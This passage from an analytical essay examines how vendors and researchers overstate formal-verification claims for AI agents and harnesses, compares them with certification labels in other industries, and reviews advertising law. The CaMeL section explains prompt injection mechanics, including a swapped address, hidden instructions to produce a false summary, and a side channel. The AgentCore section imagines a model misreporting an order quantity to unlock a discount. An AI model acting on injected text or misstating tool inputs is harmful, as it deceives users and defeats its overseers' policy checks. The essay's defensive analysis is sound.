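That is a good result, but it measures how many VALID verdicts are correct, not how many wrong answers the system catches, and it depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the check marks 800 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones VALID. Then 99% of the VALID verdicts are correct, even though 8% of the wrong answers got through. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong instead, a check with the same error rates would mark about 444 right answers and 40 wrong ones VALID, and only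 92% of the VALID verdicts would be correct. These numbers are invented, but a company whose questions are harder than the test set could see a similar drop.

#### Headline and documentation

In its December 2024 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. By August 2025, AWS had put a percentage in a headline, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, while still offering "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". In June 2026, AWS told startups that their success would depend partly on whether they could explain with "mathematical certainty, not just probabilistic assurance" what happens when their AI is wrong. *Prove It, Part 2*, published the same day under the same four names, explains why the figure is 99%, but a system that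 is right 99% of the time on a test set provides probabilistic assurance.

Buliani and colleagues also write that automated reasoning "never asserts something it cannot prove". That is a fair description of the solver but not of the product, which can assert that a mistranslated answer is valid.

The technical documentation is much better. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists what the checks don't do. They don't protect against planted instructions. They only report problems, and the customer's application has to decide whether to block the answer. A VALID verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. The documentation's example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which a policy with no variable for fake notes may pass as valid.

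Amazon broadened the claim in its announcements and its advice to startups, but stated the limits in pages that engineers read after their company has chosen the product. Others then broadened it further. A commentator at Cloud Wars described the checks as an approach to "eliminating AI hallucinations" and dropped the "up to" from the 99%. Some coverage was more careful. When Amazon first announced the checks, ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* reported that experts thought they would not be an all-encompassing solution.

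### AgentCore Policy

Amazon's other product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, is part of a harness in the sense used here. A gateway between an agent and its tools blocks every call that the customer's policies don't permit. The policies are written in Cedar, the language for access rules that OpenShell is also adopting.

A customer can write Cedar directly or describe the rule in English and have an AI model translate it into Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two checks on the result. The first checks that the policy refers to real tools and parameters. The second converts the policy to a mathematical formula and looks for mistakes such as a policy that allows everything, forbids everything or contains an impossible condition.

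These checks find real errors. In one of the post's examples, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds the condition "and the order is for more than 200 items" to the refusal. This loosens the rule, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to be refused the discount and now gets it. The analysis reports the new version as "more permissive", a change that a tired reviewer could easily miss.

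The two checks on a generated policy can't establish whether it does what the shop wanted. In one example from Amazon's documentation, an agent may process refunds below $500. If the AI model wrote 5000 by mistake when translating that rule, the policy would still pass both checks, because it would name a real tool, allow some refunds and refuse others, and contain no impossible condition. The step from English to logic is unproved, so AWS tells customers to verify that the generated policy matches their requirements.

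Buliani and colleagues describe the resulting protection in sweeping terms. They write that the rules hold however anyone prompts the agent and despite "any bugs that exist in your code". The part about prompts is well founded, because the gateway applies the rules outside the model. The part about bugs needs at least three conditions:

- The call has to go through the gateway. A bug that makes the customer's code contact the refund service directly avoids the policy altogether. The Cedar post is more careful on this point and limits enforcement to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway".
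- The policy engine has to be in the right mode. AWS offers one mode that enforces decisions and another that only logs them, for testing. A customer who forgets to switch has a correct policy that blocks nothing.
- The facts the policy relies on have to be true. In the bulk-discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. If the model writes 50 for an order of 5, the policy permits the discount, and only the discount tool itself could notice.

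Amazon's release note, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), avoids these problems. It makes the defensible claim that the product "helps ensure agents operate within defined parameters". A developer writing on DEV Community went much further, telling readers to write rules in plain English "and let AWS compile them into mathematically provable infrastructure". This confuses a language whose policies a computer can analyse with provable infrastructure, and describes the AI model that translates the rules as a compiler. The developer made these errors, though Amazon's own talk of "mathematical certainty" may have encouraged them.

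The product is also changing in a way that will make accurate summaries harder. Amazon has added a kind of policy called Dogwood. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an Amazon article, Dogwood policies can restrict sequences of actions and call content filters that judge the meaning of free text. Restricting sequences lets a policy express more of what customers want, but calling a filter makes a formal rule depend on a fallible judgment. Even if the rule "Block the message if the filter finds it inappropriate" is precise and the engine applies it correctly, offensive messages will still go out whenever the filter misses them.

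### CaMeL's provable security

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a harness design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to hijack the agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting. CaMeL handles the request roughly as follows:

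1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the name of the document, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can't make it do anything else.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

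An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is written before the second model reads the notes. The attacker can still replace Bob's address with another one. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so the policy can block sending a private document to it.

The abstract of the revised paper reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, "with provable security". An undefended agent solved 84%. The 77% measures usefulness. It is the share of tasks the agent could still complete under the protection, which is meant to apply to every task. The figure is easy to misread as meaning that the agent is provably secure 77% of the time.

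Cryptographers call a scheme provably secure if they can show that an attacker with stated powers can't achieve a stated goal. The proof doesn't cover other attackers or goals, and specialists don't expect it to. Debenedetti and colleagues argue in a similar way that CaMeL is secure, based on its design. They don't offer a machine-checked proof that the interpreter's code is correct, so "provable security" and "formally verified" are different claims here, though a buyer would probably treat them as the same.

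The paper openly excludes some attacks, mainly those that change only text. If an email contains hidden instructions to summarise it falsely, the agent may give the user a false summary, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this as long as no action or flow of data changes. The paper also discusses side channels, in which an attacker learns a secret indirectly. For example, if a program loads an image from a website once for each item in a private list, the website's owner can count the visits to learn the list's length. Somebody also has to write the security policies, which may be wrong or may ask for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests.

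The title overstates the result. Most people would say a prompt injection has succeeded if a hidden instruction makes an assistant lie to its user, and CaMeL doesn't defeat that attack. Still, this is a mild case of misreporting, because the paper states the limits after the abstract.

### Two headlines about the same proofs

Coverage of Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries suggests that lack of space doesn't always excuse a broad headline. The work concerned ordinary libraries, not a harness, but it produced a clear comparison.

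Smith (2026) headlined an article *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*. The next day, EconoTimes (2026) published *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*. The second headline is much more accurate because it names the property proved (no crashes) and the parts of the libraries covered (239 points where existing tests feed in data). The EconoTimes article adds that the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical description of one kind of processor and of Linux, and that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

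Smith's headline isn't false, and the summary correctly refers to "security properties". But a programmer who sees only the headline could reasonably assume that someone had verified everything the 123 libraries do. Anthropic made this mistake easier by opening its own account with the need "to prove that code is free of bugs" before describing proofs of something narrower, though it also devoted a chapter to the limitations. A better headline would mention fuzz-test entry points, but few people know what those are.

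### Verified, guaranteed, provable

Sometimes nobody widens anything, and the writer and the reader just understand a word differently.

"Verified" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* observes that companies selling coding agents typically use it to mean that the agent ran tests, criticised its own output or had another model judge it. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a company selling formal verification, says the main difference is that with a proof, you know when you are done. A "verified agent" could therefore be one with a machine-checked proof or one whose work another model approved.

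"Guaranteed" also has a range of meanings. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, built a harness for an agent that writes briefings about Korean companies. The harness blocks answers that recommend investments or reveal internal records. Their evidence for what they call "code-owned guarantees" is that the harness's checks passed in all 270 runs with three different models, plus a test of whether the harness detected deliberate rule violations. The testing is respectable and plainly described. But if the 270 runs were a random sample of real use, they would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.1%. Moon and Varshney, in another 2026 paper about harnesses, use "guarantee" for a theorem about every possible action.

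"Provable" can mean that someone has proved a thing, or only that it is the kind of thing one could prove. Cedar, for example, is a language designed so that computers can prove facts about its policies. A harness that uses Cedar can be called "provable" in the second sense even if nobody has proved the right facts about a particular customer's policy, and even if that policy lacks the properties the customer wants.

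### Why people widen claims

Buliani and colleagues are unusually frank about the commercial reasons. They advise startups that investors will be impressed if they can say they check their AI's outputs against formal policies, and call this "proof that risk is being managed proactively". The article is about mathematical proof, but it uses the word in a different sense here.

Amazon estimates that having people review 100,000 chatbot conversations a month costs $80,000, while Automated Reasoning checks cost $13.60. The saving is that large only if the two services are equivalent, and a human reviewer might also notice that the doctor's note is fake, that the customer is upset or that the policy itself has a mistake. The more narrowly Amazon describes what the checks establish, the less human review they can be said to replace, so the sales argument depends on a broad description.

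Competition makes this misreporting worse. Suppose one vendor publishes two pages of assumptions and another writes "mathematically guaranteed" on its website. To a buyer who can't read either proof, the careful vendor's product seems to have more problems. Cryspen was competing for such buyers when it advertised "the highest level of assurance" for libcrux.

Researchers have a weaker version of the same incentive, because promising safety in a title attracts more readers than describing a workspace rule, an allowlist and a step limit. Journalists work mostly from material that companies and researchers give them, and studies in other fields have found that exaggeration often starts in press releases.

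Buyers are partly responsible too. A manager who has to approve an agent would like a single sentence that settles the matter, and "the harness is formally verified" can go straight into the approval form. If the sentence is instead "the harness is formally verified to block refunds above $100, provided nothing else can reach the payment system", the manager also has to find out what else can reach the payment system.

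## How other industries label certified parts

An electrician deciding whether to connect a control panel can't test every part, and neither can a government office buying encrypted software or a manager who wants one sentence about a harness. They rely on marks and short phrases instead. Several industries have rules for these labels that distinguish a certified part from a certified product. People often misuse the labels, but a buyer who knows the rules can usually tell what was assessed.

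### UL Recognized and UL Listed

UL, an American product-safety company, has two deliberately different marks. The familiar one, the letters "UL" in a circle with the word "LISTED", is for complete appliances and for equipment that electricians install in buildings. The other, the Recognized Component Mark, is a backward "R" and "U" without a circle. UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification* explains that it is for parts that manufacturers build into something larger, such as switches, motors, circuit boards and plastics.

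In a guide for electrical inspectors, UL (2014) compares a certified part to an engine and the finished product to a car, and points out that not every engine is compatible with every car. UL does limited testing on a part and sets "conditions of acceptability" for how a manufacturer may use it. For a contactor, a heavy-duty switch, the conditions might allow only factory wiring. They might also require someone to check the distance between its live metal and the surrounding case in the finished product.

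The maker of the part may display the component mark, which saves its customers from repeating the tests. A customer who wants the Listing Mark must still meet the conditions and have UL evaluate samples of the finished product.

UL's guide shows two industrial control panels. The first was assembled on site from Recognized parts. Every part has a genuine UL mark, but the panel isn't Listed because UL never evaluated the parts together or intended them for assembly on site. The second panel may contain the same kinds of parts, but UL evaluated it as a complete product. UL advises inspectors to treat a product with only the component mark as unlisted.

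The confusion persists even with two distinct marks. *Recognized Versus Listed* (2016), an article in the trade magazine EC&M, reports that many electricians look for any UL mark and carry on with the job if they find one. Salespeople add to the confusion by describing unlisted products with phrases such as "It's UL approved" and "It uses UL components", according to *Secrets of Product Listing Part 3* (2018) from ETC, a maker of stage lighting.

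A product with tested components is probably better than one without, so ETC goes slightly too far when it argues that such phrases mean nothing at all to a buyer. Still, the phrases describe only the components, when the buyer asked about the product as a whole.

### A FIPS 140 module inside another product

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart then issue a numbered certificate. The certificate is commercially valuable because US federal agencies may use only validated modules where they require encryption. NIST says in its FAQ that it treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

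Software companies often build an already certified module into their own product. Under NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases*, a vendor may write "FIPS 140-3 validated" if the module is itself the product, but must use "FIPS 140-3 Inside" if the product merely contains the module. Both phrases require the certificate number, which is more useful than the phrase because anyone can use it to look up the exact version that passed and the environment in which the laboratory tested it. The entry may also include conditions or limitations on the module's use, as NIST's *Caveats* explains.

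Even with the certificate, NIST says there is "no assurance" that the product uses the module properly. A messaging app could encrypt every message with a validated module and then save a readable copy in a log file. It could also use the module for messages but untested code for attachments.

To address the second problem, NIST suggests that buyers ask the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the module provides *all* the cryptographic services in the product. This requirement is complete mediation applied to encryption. The buyer can compare the letter with NIST's public entry, and if the two disagree, the vendor isn't offering a validated solution. The letter is still only the vendor's word about how the product works, but it puts that claim in a signed record.

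*Deconstructing FIPS 140-3*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through validation, lists the confusion between "Inside" and "validated" first among five common myths. The word "compliant" can also mislead. NIST lets vendors use it, but it means only that the vendor believes the product meets the standard. A buyer could easily think "FIPS 140-3 compliant" is a stronger claim than "Inside", although "Inside" at least requires a certificate for part of the product.

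Labels can also outlast the evidence behind them. NIST scheduled certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 standard to move to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026, the last day agencies could use those modules in new systems. NIST's logo rules still allow "FIPS 140-2 Inside" for a historical certificate. The phrase can therefore be permissible on a brochure even when the module is no longer suitable for the buyer's new system, and only the certificate's public entry shows whether it is historical.

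### The "safety element out of context"

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, normally requires working out what a failure would do. A company that makes chips for cars usually can't do this because it doesn't know which cars they will end up in. Instead, it usually writes down the safety requirements it expects a future car to have and the conditions it expects the car to provide, then develops the chip based on those assumptions. A chip developed this way is called a "safety element out of context". ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association, describes how this works for software.

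The supplier's evidence shows that the part meets the assumed requirements up to a certain Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. This evidence holds only if the "assumptions of use" are true in the car. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) gives examples of these assumptions, such as timing constraints and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier lists the assumptions in a safety manual, which also explains how to integrate the part. In the assume-guarantee notation used earlier, the supplier provides ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and the car maker has to show that A holds.

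Such a part has no special mark, so the wording has to be careful. Texas Instruments says one of its components "aids in achieving systematic integrity up to ASIL-B". The phrasing is clumsy but accurate, because whether a function in the car reaches ASIL B also depends on the rest of the design.

ZVEI lists what the integrator must do:

- check that the assumed requirements match the real ones
- make sure that the assumptions of use hold, or add safety measures if they don't
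- deal separately with any requirement the part doesn't cover
- follow the safety manual and justify any departure from it

Microchip likewise requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use in the safety manual for its devices, and its *Abbreviations and Definitions* also makes them responsible for verifying those assumptions.

Another chapter of ZVEI's guideline describes software that locks a car's steering column only when the car is stationary. The software gets the speed from another control unit over the car's internal network. If the speed arrives as zero while the car is moving, the software locks the steering, as designed. ZVEI's remedy is to accept a zero only if the message passes checks on its order and contents. If a supplier sold this software as a safety element out of context, the reliability of the speed signal would be an assumption of use. A car maker who overlooked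 that assumption could build a dangerous car from a part that met all its requirements.

ZVEI warns that customers can easily overlook integration work. Because suppliers develop general-purpose parts for many kinds of car, customers also get features they don't need, and the integrator has to make sure that nothing in the car calls them. A company that installs a general-purpose agent harness has the same job if the harness includes a shell tool the company doesn't need.

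The convention also has less official backing than its technical vocabulary suggests. ZVEI refers readers to Part 10 of the standard for the concept, and ISO (2018) describes that part as informative only. When ZVEI published its guideline, safety assessors had no qualification scheme, and the industry relied on their experience and reputation.

### Partly completed machinery

European law specifies who must do what for industrial machines. A robot arm without a tool or a task is typical "partly completed machinery". It can't do a specific job on its own, and its maker sells it only to be built into a machine.

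Directive 2006/42/EC applies until 19 January 2027. Article 13, in the European Union (2019) consolidated text, requires the maker of the arm to prepare technical documentation, assembly instructions and a "declaration of incorporation". Annex VI of the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires the instructions to describe the conditions for building the arm into the final machine safely, and these conditions are assumptions of use.

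*Declaration of Incorporation*, from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, explains that the arm doesn't get a CE mark, the symbol manufacturers use to indicate that a product meets EU requirements. Instead, the maker declares which of the essential health and safety requirements the arm meets. The maker also has to state in the declaration that nobody may put the arm into service until someone has declared the *final* machine in conformity. This is the most important limit on the maker's claim, and the other conventions rely on the buyer to know such limits.

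The company that builds the final machine has to assess it, add protection where the parts meet, issue a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. HSENI notes that this company isn't responsible for the aspects of the arm's design that the first declaration covers.

HSENI describes the reverse of the usual misuse. A manufacturer might leave the guards off a complete machine and call it "partly complete" to avoid the full assessment. The law doesn't allow this and requires any product that can operate as a machine to have all its safeguards. Similarly, an AI vendor could sell a ready-to-use agent as a "component" so that its customers would bear the responsibility.

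The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the German accident insurers' association, explains that manufacturers get no transitional period in which to choose between the two. The division of labour stays the same, and the declaration of incorporation must still include the warning about the final machine. The maker takes responsibility for the part's compliance by issuing the declaration, and must keep it up to date.

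Under the Regulation, anyone who later makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects. Private individuals who alter their own machines for their own use are exempt. A physical or digital change is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard, or increases an existing risk, enough that the machine needs further protection.

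Some parts do get a CE mark. The Regulation treats a safety component sold separately, such as an emergency stop device, as a product in its own right, and its examples include "software ensuring safety functions". A CE mark on the emergency stop is therefore not evidence that the machine around it has one.

### Windows NT and the C2 rating

From the 1980s, the US government rated the security of operating systems against criteria known as the Orange Book. The C2 level required a system to identify its users, record what they did, let them control access to their own files, and prevent anyone from recovering another person's deleted data. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* calls C2 the highest level generally thought achievable for a general-purpose operating system, so the rating was worth advertising.

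Windows NT 3.5 was the first version to earn the rating. But Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* acknowledges that the evaluators had rated it as a standalone system and were still evaluating its networking. A company that bought NT Server to share files between computers, the usual reason to buy a server, was using it in a way the rating did not cover. Even the standalone rating had conditions. Microsoft told customers that, as a first step towards a secure installation, they had to obtain a particular service pack (a bundle of updates) and a security guide for administrators.

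The evaluation of NT 4.0 was broader. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* reports that it included networked computers as well as standalone ones. The evaluated product was still very specific:

- Windows NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one further security patch
- four models of Compaq Proliant computer
- six roles, such as a server that manages a network's user accounts

Microsoft published a checklist for reproducing this configuration. The required steps included setting a power-on password, turning on the hardware's boot protection and removing a networking service called the NetBIOS Interface.

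The boot protection, for example, matters because Windows NT can check file permissions only while it is running. If someone starts the computer from their own disk with a different operating system, that system can read the files without that check. The shell tool that avoids the path check leaves the same kind of gap.

Microsoft didn't publish figures for how many customers used the evaluated configuration, but it must have been a small minority. The configuration required a Compaq Proliant, which excluded anyone with a computer from another manufacturer, whatever software they ran. It also excluded almost everyone with an ordinary office PC, because Compaq sold the Proliant line as servers, even though the evaluation included the Workstation edition of NT. Microsoft wrote that "not all customers will deploy Windows NT in the C2 configuration".

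The evaluation's timing widened the gap. Microsoft released NT 4.0 in 1996, but the evaluation finished in late 1999, a few months before Windows 2000 went on sale. A senior National Security Agency official then welcomed the fact that the rating applied to the "current shipping Service Pack", which suggests that buyers could not assume a rating covered the version on sale.

Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* distinguishes between using an evaluated configuration and having a certified system. *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, also from Microsoft, adds that "no operating system is ever C2 certified", because certification applies to one installation, with its hardware, software and surroundings. Each site therefore had to obtain its own certification. These details come from Microsoft rather than the evaluators' report, but a company has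 little reason to invent limits on its own product's rating.

The same company told customers that the evaluation was significant "even for customers who don't need to deploy the C2 configuration". It had a point, because the evaluators had the full source code and could ask for changes at any point, so everyone who used that code benefited from the fixes. That is a reason to think better of the code, but it doesn't extend the rating to a computer with different settings. The evaluation may have been sound, but people wrongly attached its result to the name "Windows NT", which covered every installation in the world.

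### What the conventions have in common

| Convention | What someone assessed | What the maker or vendor may say | What the integrator must still do | How people misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL component mark | A part, within its conditions of acceptability | "Recognized Component" | Meet the conditions and have the finished product Listed | Presenting the part's mark as approval of the product |
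| FIPS 140 | One version of a cryptographic module | "FIPS 140-3 Inside", with the certificate number | Use the module correctly, and for all encryption | Calling the product "validated" |
| Safety element out of context | A part, against assumed requirements | That it helps to achieve a certain ASIL | Show that the assumptions hold in the car | Overlooking the assumptions |
| Declaration of incorporation | An incomplete machine, which its maker assesses | Which requirements it meets, without a CE mark | Assess the final machine, declare its conformity and attach the CE mark | Calling a complete machine incomplete |
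| C2 rating | An operating system in stated configurations | That it has a C2 evaluation | Reproduce a configuration and have the site certified | Applying the rating to every installation |

Giving certified parts a different mark from whole systems is easiest for buyers, who only have to recognise it. UL and NIST both do this, and the EU gets a similar effect by withholding the CE mark from incomplete machines. C2 made no such distinction, so administrators could say they ran a C2-rated operating system whether they had followed the whole checklist or ignored it.

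All five conventions put their assumptions in writing, under different names such as "conditions of acceptability" and "assembly instructions". This helps only people who read them. The electricians in EC&M's article look for the mark and don't read the conditions.

Buyers can check whether a certificate applies to them if the claim names the certified configuration, as with NIST's version number and Microsoft's list of computers. The NT certificate did not apply to most NT customers.

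The conventions differ most over who is responsible for the finished product. European law is the strictest, because one company must sign for the final machine, and a later modification can transfer that duty to someone else. If the online shop's agent were a machine, whoever gave it a web browser and a login for the payments page might well become its manufacturer. FIPS 140 is much weaker here. NIST's validation doesn't cover whether the module is used correctly, and the vendor can sell the finished product without having it assessed.

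### Where the comparison with AI agents weakens

UL can evaluate samples because the next thousand kettles from the factory will be practically identical to them. An agent's harness, by contrast, may change every week. The model can also change without any action by the deploying company if it runs on its developer's servers. If evaluations were as slow as the C2 process, agents would be out of use by the time they were rated.

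This is less of a problem for the proof than for the rest of the agent. Dafny checked each PocketFlow proof in seconds, so a developer could rerun them all for every release, provided the build doesn't skip any, as Cryspen's did. A developer can't repeat months of model testing that quickly.

The assumptions are also harder to check for an agent. An engineer can measure the temperature inside a case or the distance between two wires. To check a condition such as "the agent has no other way to reach the payment system", someone has to go through every tool, password and network connection the agent has.

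Some organisations now offer to certify whole agents. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard for agents themselves. Auditors also certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI rather than any particular agent.

UL's Listing Mark matters because inspectors look for it before they approve an installation, and a FIPS certificate matters because federal agencies must require one. No certificate for whole agents appears to have similar backing yet, though new schemes are emerging quickly enough that this could change within months. For now, a company that combines a verified harness with a model and its own tools has to do the integrator's work itself, usually without an inspector to check it.

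## What the law says about overstated safety claims

Nobody has to inspect an AI agent before a company installs it, but whoever sells the agent still has to obey advertising law. Suppose a software vendor sells the online shop its customer-service agent and prints this sentence in the brochure:

> Our agent is formally verified safe.

The vendor's only evidence is a proof that the harness's refund check never approves more than $100. General advertising rules apply directly to the vendor's safety claim. Rules on environmental claims describe the vendor's mistake more precisely, but they don't cover AI safety. California and New York have laws about false statements on AI risk, but they apply only to companies that train very large models.

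### Advertising a level of proof

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's policy statement on advertising substantiation, attached to a 1984 decision that an appeals court later upheld, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. An advertiser without one violates Section 5 even if the claim later turns out to be true.

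How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider sufficient. If an advertiser claims to have a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", it must have "at least the advertised level of substantiation".

"Formally verified" refers to a kind of evidence, so a vendor that advertises its agent as formally verified to be safe needs a proof that the agent is safe. The proof about refunds doesn't show that. Excellent test results couldn't replace the missing proof, though they could support a claim about testing. Since nobody has written a specification for the safety of an agent, it is hard to see how any vendor could have the proof it advertises.

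The vendor might reply that engineers understand "formally verified" more narrowly. The FTC says it challenges only reasonable interpretations of an advertisement, so this defence might work for technical documentation. It is weak for a brochure aimed at shop managers, and the meaning of "safe" would be unclear even to an engineer. Advertisers also need evidence for claims they only imply, if a reasonable reader would infer them.

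A vendor must also have a basis for a claim when it makes the claim. If it prints the brochure in March and finishes a suitable proof in June, it had no basis in March. Because of the later proof, the FTC may decide not to sue or may impose a narrower order, but it doesn't have to. The same reasoning suggests that a vendor who changes the harness every week should check that the proof still applies to the version it is advertising.

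### The Green Guides on products, packages and parts

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, address claims that confuse a part with the whole. Under the guides, an environmental claim should specify whether it refers to the product, the packaging, a service, or only a portion of one of these, unless the context makes this clear.

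One example is a new shower curtain in a plastic package labelled "recyclable". A shopper can't tell whether the word refers to the package or the curtain, so the label is deceptive if any part of either can't be recycled, apart from minor, incidental components. The label "recycled" on a soft drink bottle is acceptable even if the cap is made of new plastic, because the cap is a minor component.

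The exception for minor components does not apply when a small component significantly limits the ability to recycle the product, so an unqualified "recyclable" claim is deceptive in that case. The same reasoning fits AI agents well. An unverified shell tool may be a tiny fraction of an agent's code, but its size is irrelevant if it lets the agent bypass the verified check. The exception would not cover the model anyway, because the model is not a minor component.

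The Guides also advise against unqualified general claims such as "eco-friendly", because people read so many benefits into them that a seller is unlikely to have evidence for every one. "Safe" has the same problem. A seller can write "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" if the second part is prominent and true of essentially the whole product, the recycled materials make the product better for the environment overall, and nothing else in the advertisement is misleading.

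By analogy, "Safe: formally verified refund limit" would still be doubtful, since a refund limit may contribute little to the agent's overall safety. An independent certificate would not be enough either, because under the Guides a seller who displays a certifier's seal still needs evidence for everything the seal reasonably conveys.

The Green Guides are not binding on the FTC or the public, and they cover only environmental claims, so the AI vendor could not be accused of violating them. They are still useful evidence of how the FTC thinks buyers understand claims about a product's parts, because they give the FTC's interpretation of Section 5, which also applies to the brochure. They also cover sales between businesses, which is how companies usually buy agents.

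### accessiBe and "any website"

The FTC has applied Section 5 to a company that claimed its software add-on fixed the whole product around it. accessiBe sold website owners a plug-in called accessWidget, mostly for $490 a year. The company advertised that one line of code and its AI would make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. It said this would take 48 hours, and that a new scan every 24 hours would keep the site compliant as its content changed.

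A website complies only if every element on it meets the relevant criteria, so accessiBe was making a claim about the whole site. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, the plug-in often failed at tasks it was supposed to perform. It left some keyboard users stuck in a search box. On one site, software that reads pages aloud to blind users would have described a picture of meat as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate".

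The plug-in also didn't fix PDF files, audio or video unless the site owner bought additional services. It didn't fix pages on other companies' domains, which many sites use for payments and reservations, so a shopper with a disability might be able to browse a shop's products but not buy one. This limit is the closest parallel to that of a verified harness, whose guarantee doesn't cover actions that bypass it.

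accessiBe did mention some of these limits, but in its terms of service, blog posts and minor pages of its website. The FTC objected that no such disclosure was close to the main claim or as prominent. A vendor who prints "formally verified safe" in a brochure and lists the assumptions in a code repository would be open to the same objection.

The case against accessiBe was stronger than a case against the harness vendor would be, because accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked, whereas the vendor's proof is sound within its scope. But the FTC charged that accessiBe's claims were "false or misleading or were not substantiated", and showing that a claim was not substantiated doesn't require showing that the product failed.

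The FTC voted 3-0 in April 2025 to approve the final order against accessiBe. The order requires the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence to support the claim. Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* adds that the order lasts twenty years and requires annual compliance reports.

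The payment covered the overstated claim and two other counts, which concerned articles that looked like independent reviews, including one for which accessiBe had paid $1,900. The company settled through a consent order, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order binds only accessiBe, but other companies have reason to take note of it. When the FTC announced the proposed settlement, Samuel Levine, who then directed its consumer protection bureau, said, "Overstating a product's AI or other capabilities without adequate evidence is deceptive".

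### The European ban on whole-product claims

Where the Green Guides give advice about parts, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) bans making an environmental claim about an entire product "when it concerns only a certain aspect of the product". Its example is a product advertised as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. The ban also covers claims about a trader's entire business that are true of only one activity.

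The directive also creates a label for producers' durability guarantees of more than two years. A producer can't use the label for a guarantee that covers only certain components.

Member states had to apply the rules from 27 September 2026, and Clancy's *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (2026) reported the next day that they had taken effect. But a directive works through national laws, and some countries were late. Linklaters' *The Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* reports that in May the European Commission opened proceedings against 20 member states that had not notified it of complete national measures.

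The ban covers only environmental claims, which the directive defines as claims about impact on the environment, so exaggerating a proof doesn't violate it. The vendor's sentence would be an obvious violation if the ban also covered safety claims. An AI company could break the rule by advertising that its agent runs on renewable energy when only one of its data centres does.

#### The general rule for consumers

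The ban adds to an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers every industry. That law prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, including its risks, its fitness for purpose and the results of "tests or checks carried out on the product". A formal proof is plausibly such a check, so the older law could apply to a claim of "formally verified safe".

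The two rules differ in what an authority has to show. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a guidance document that isn't legally binding, explains that practices on the directive's blacklist, such as the whole-product environmental claim, are unlawful in all circumstances. For the general rule, an authority must also show that the claim is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Even accurate information can break the general rule if it is presented deceptively.

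The general rule applies only to claims made to consumers. The vendor's brochure is addressed to a business, so it falls under a separate law on misleading advertising, Directive 2006/114/EC, unless a country has extended its consumer rules to businesses. If the shop copies the sentence onto its own website to reassure customers, the consumer rule applies to the shop, which would then have to defend a claim about a proof it probably doesn't have the expertise to check.

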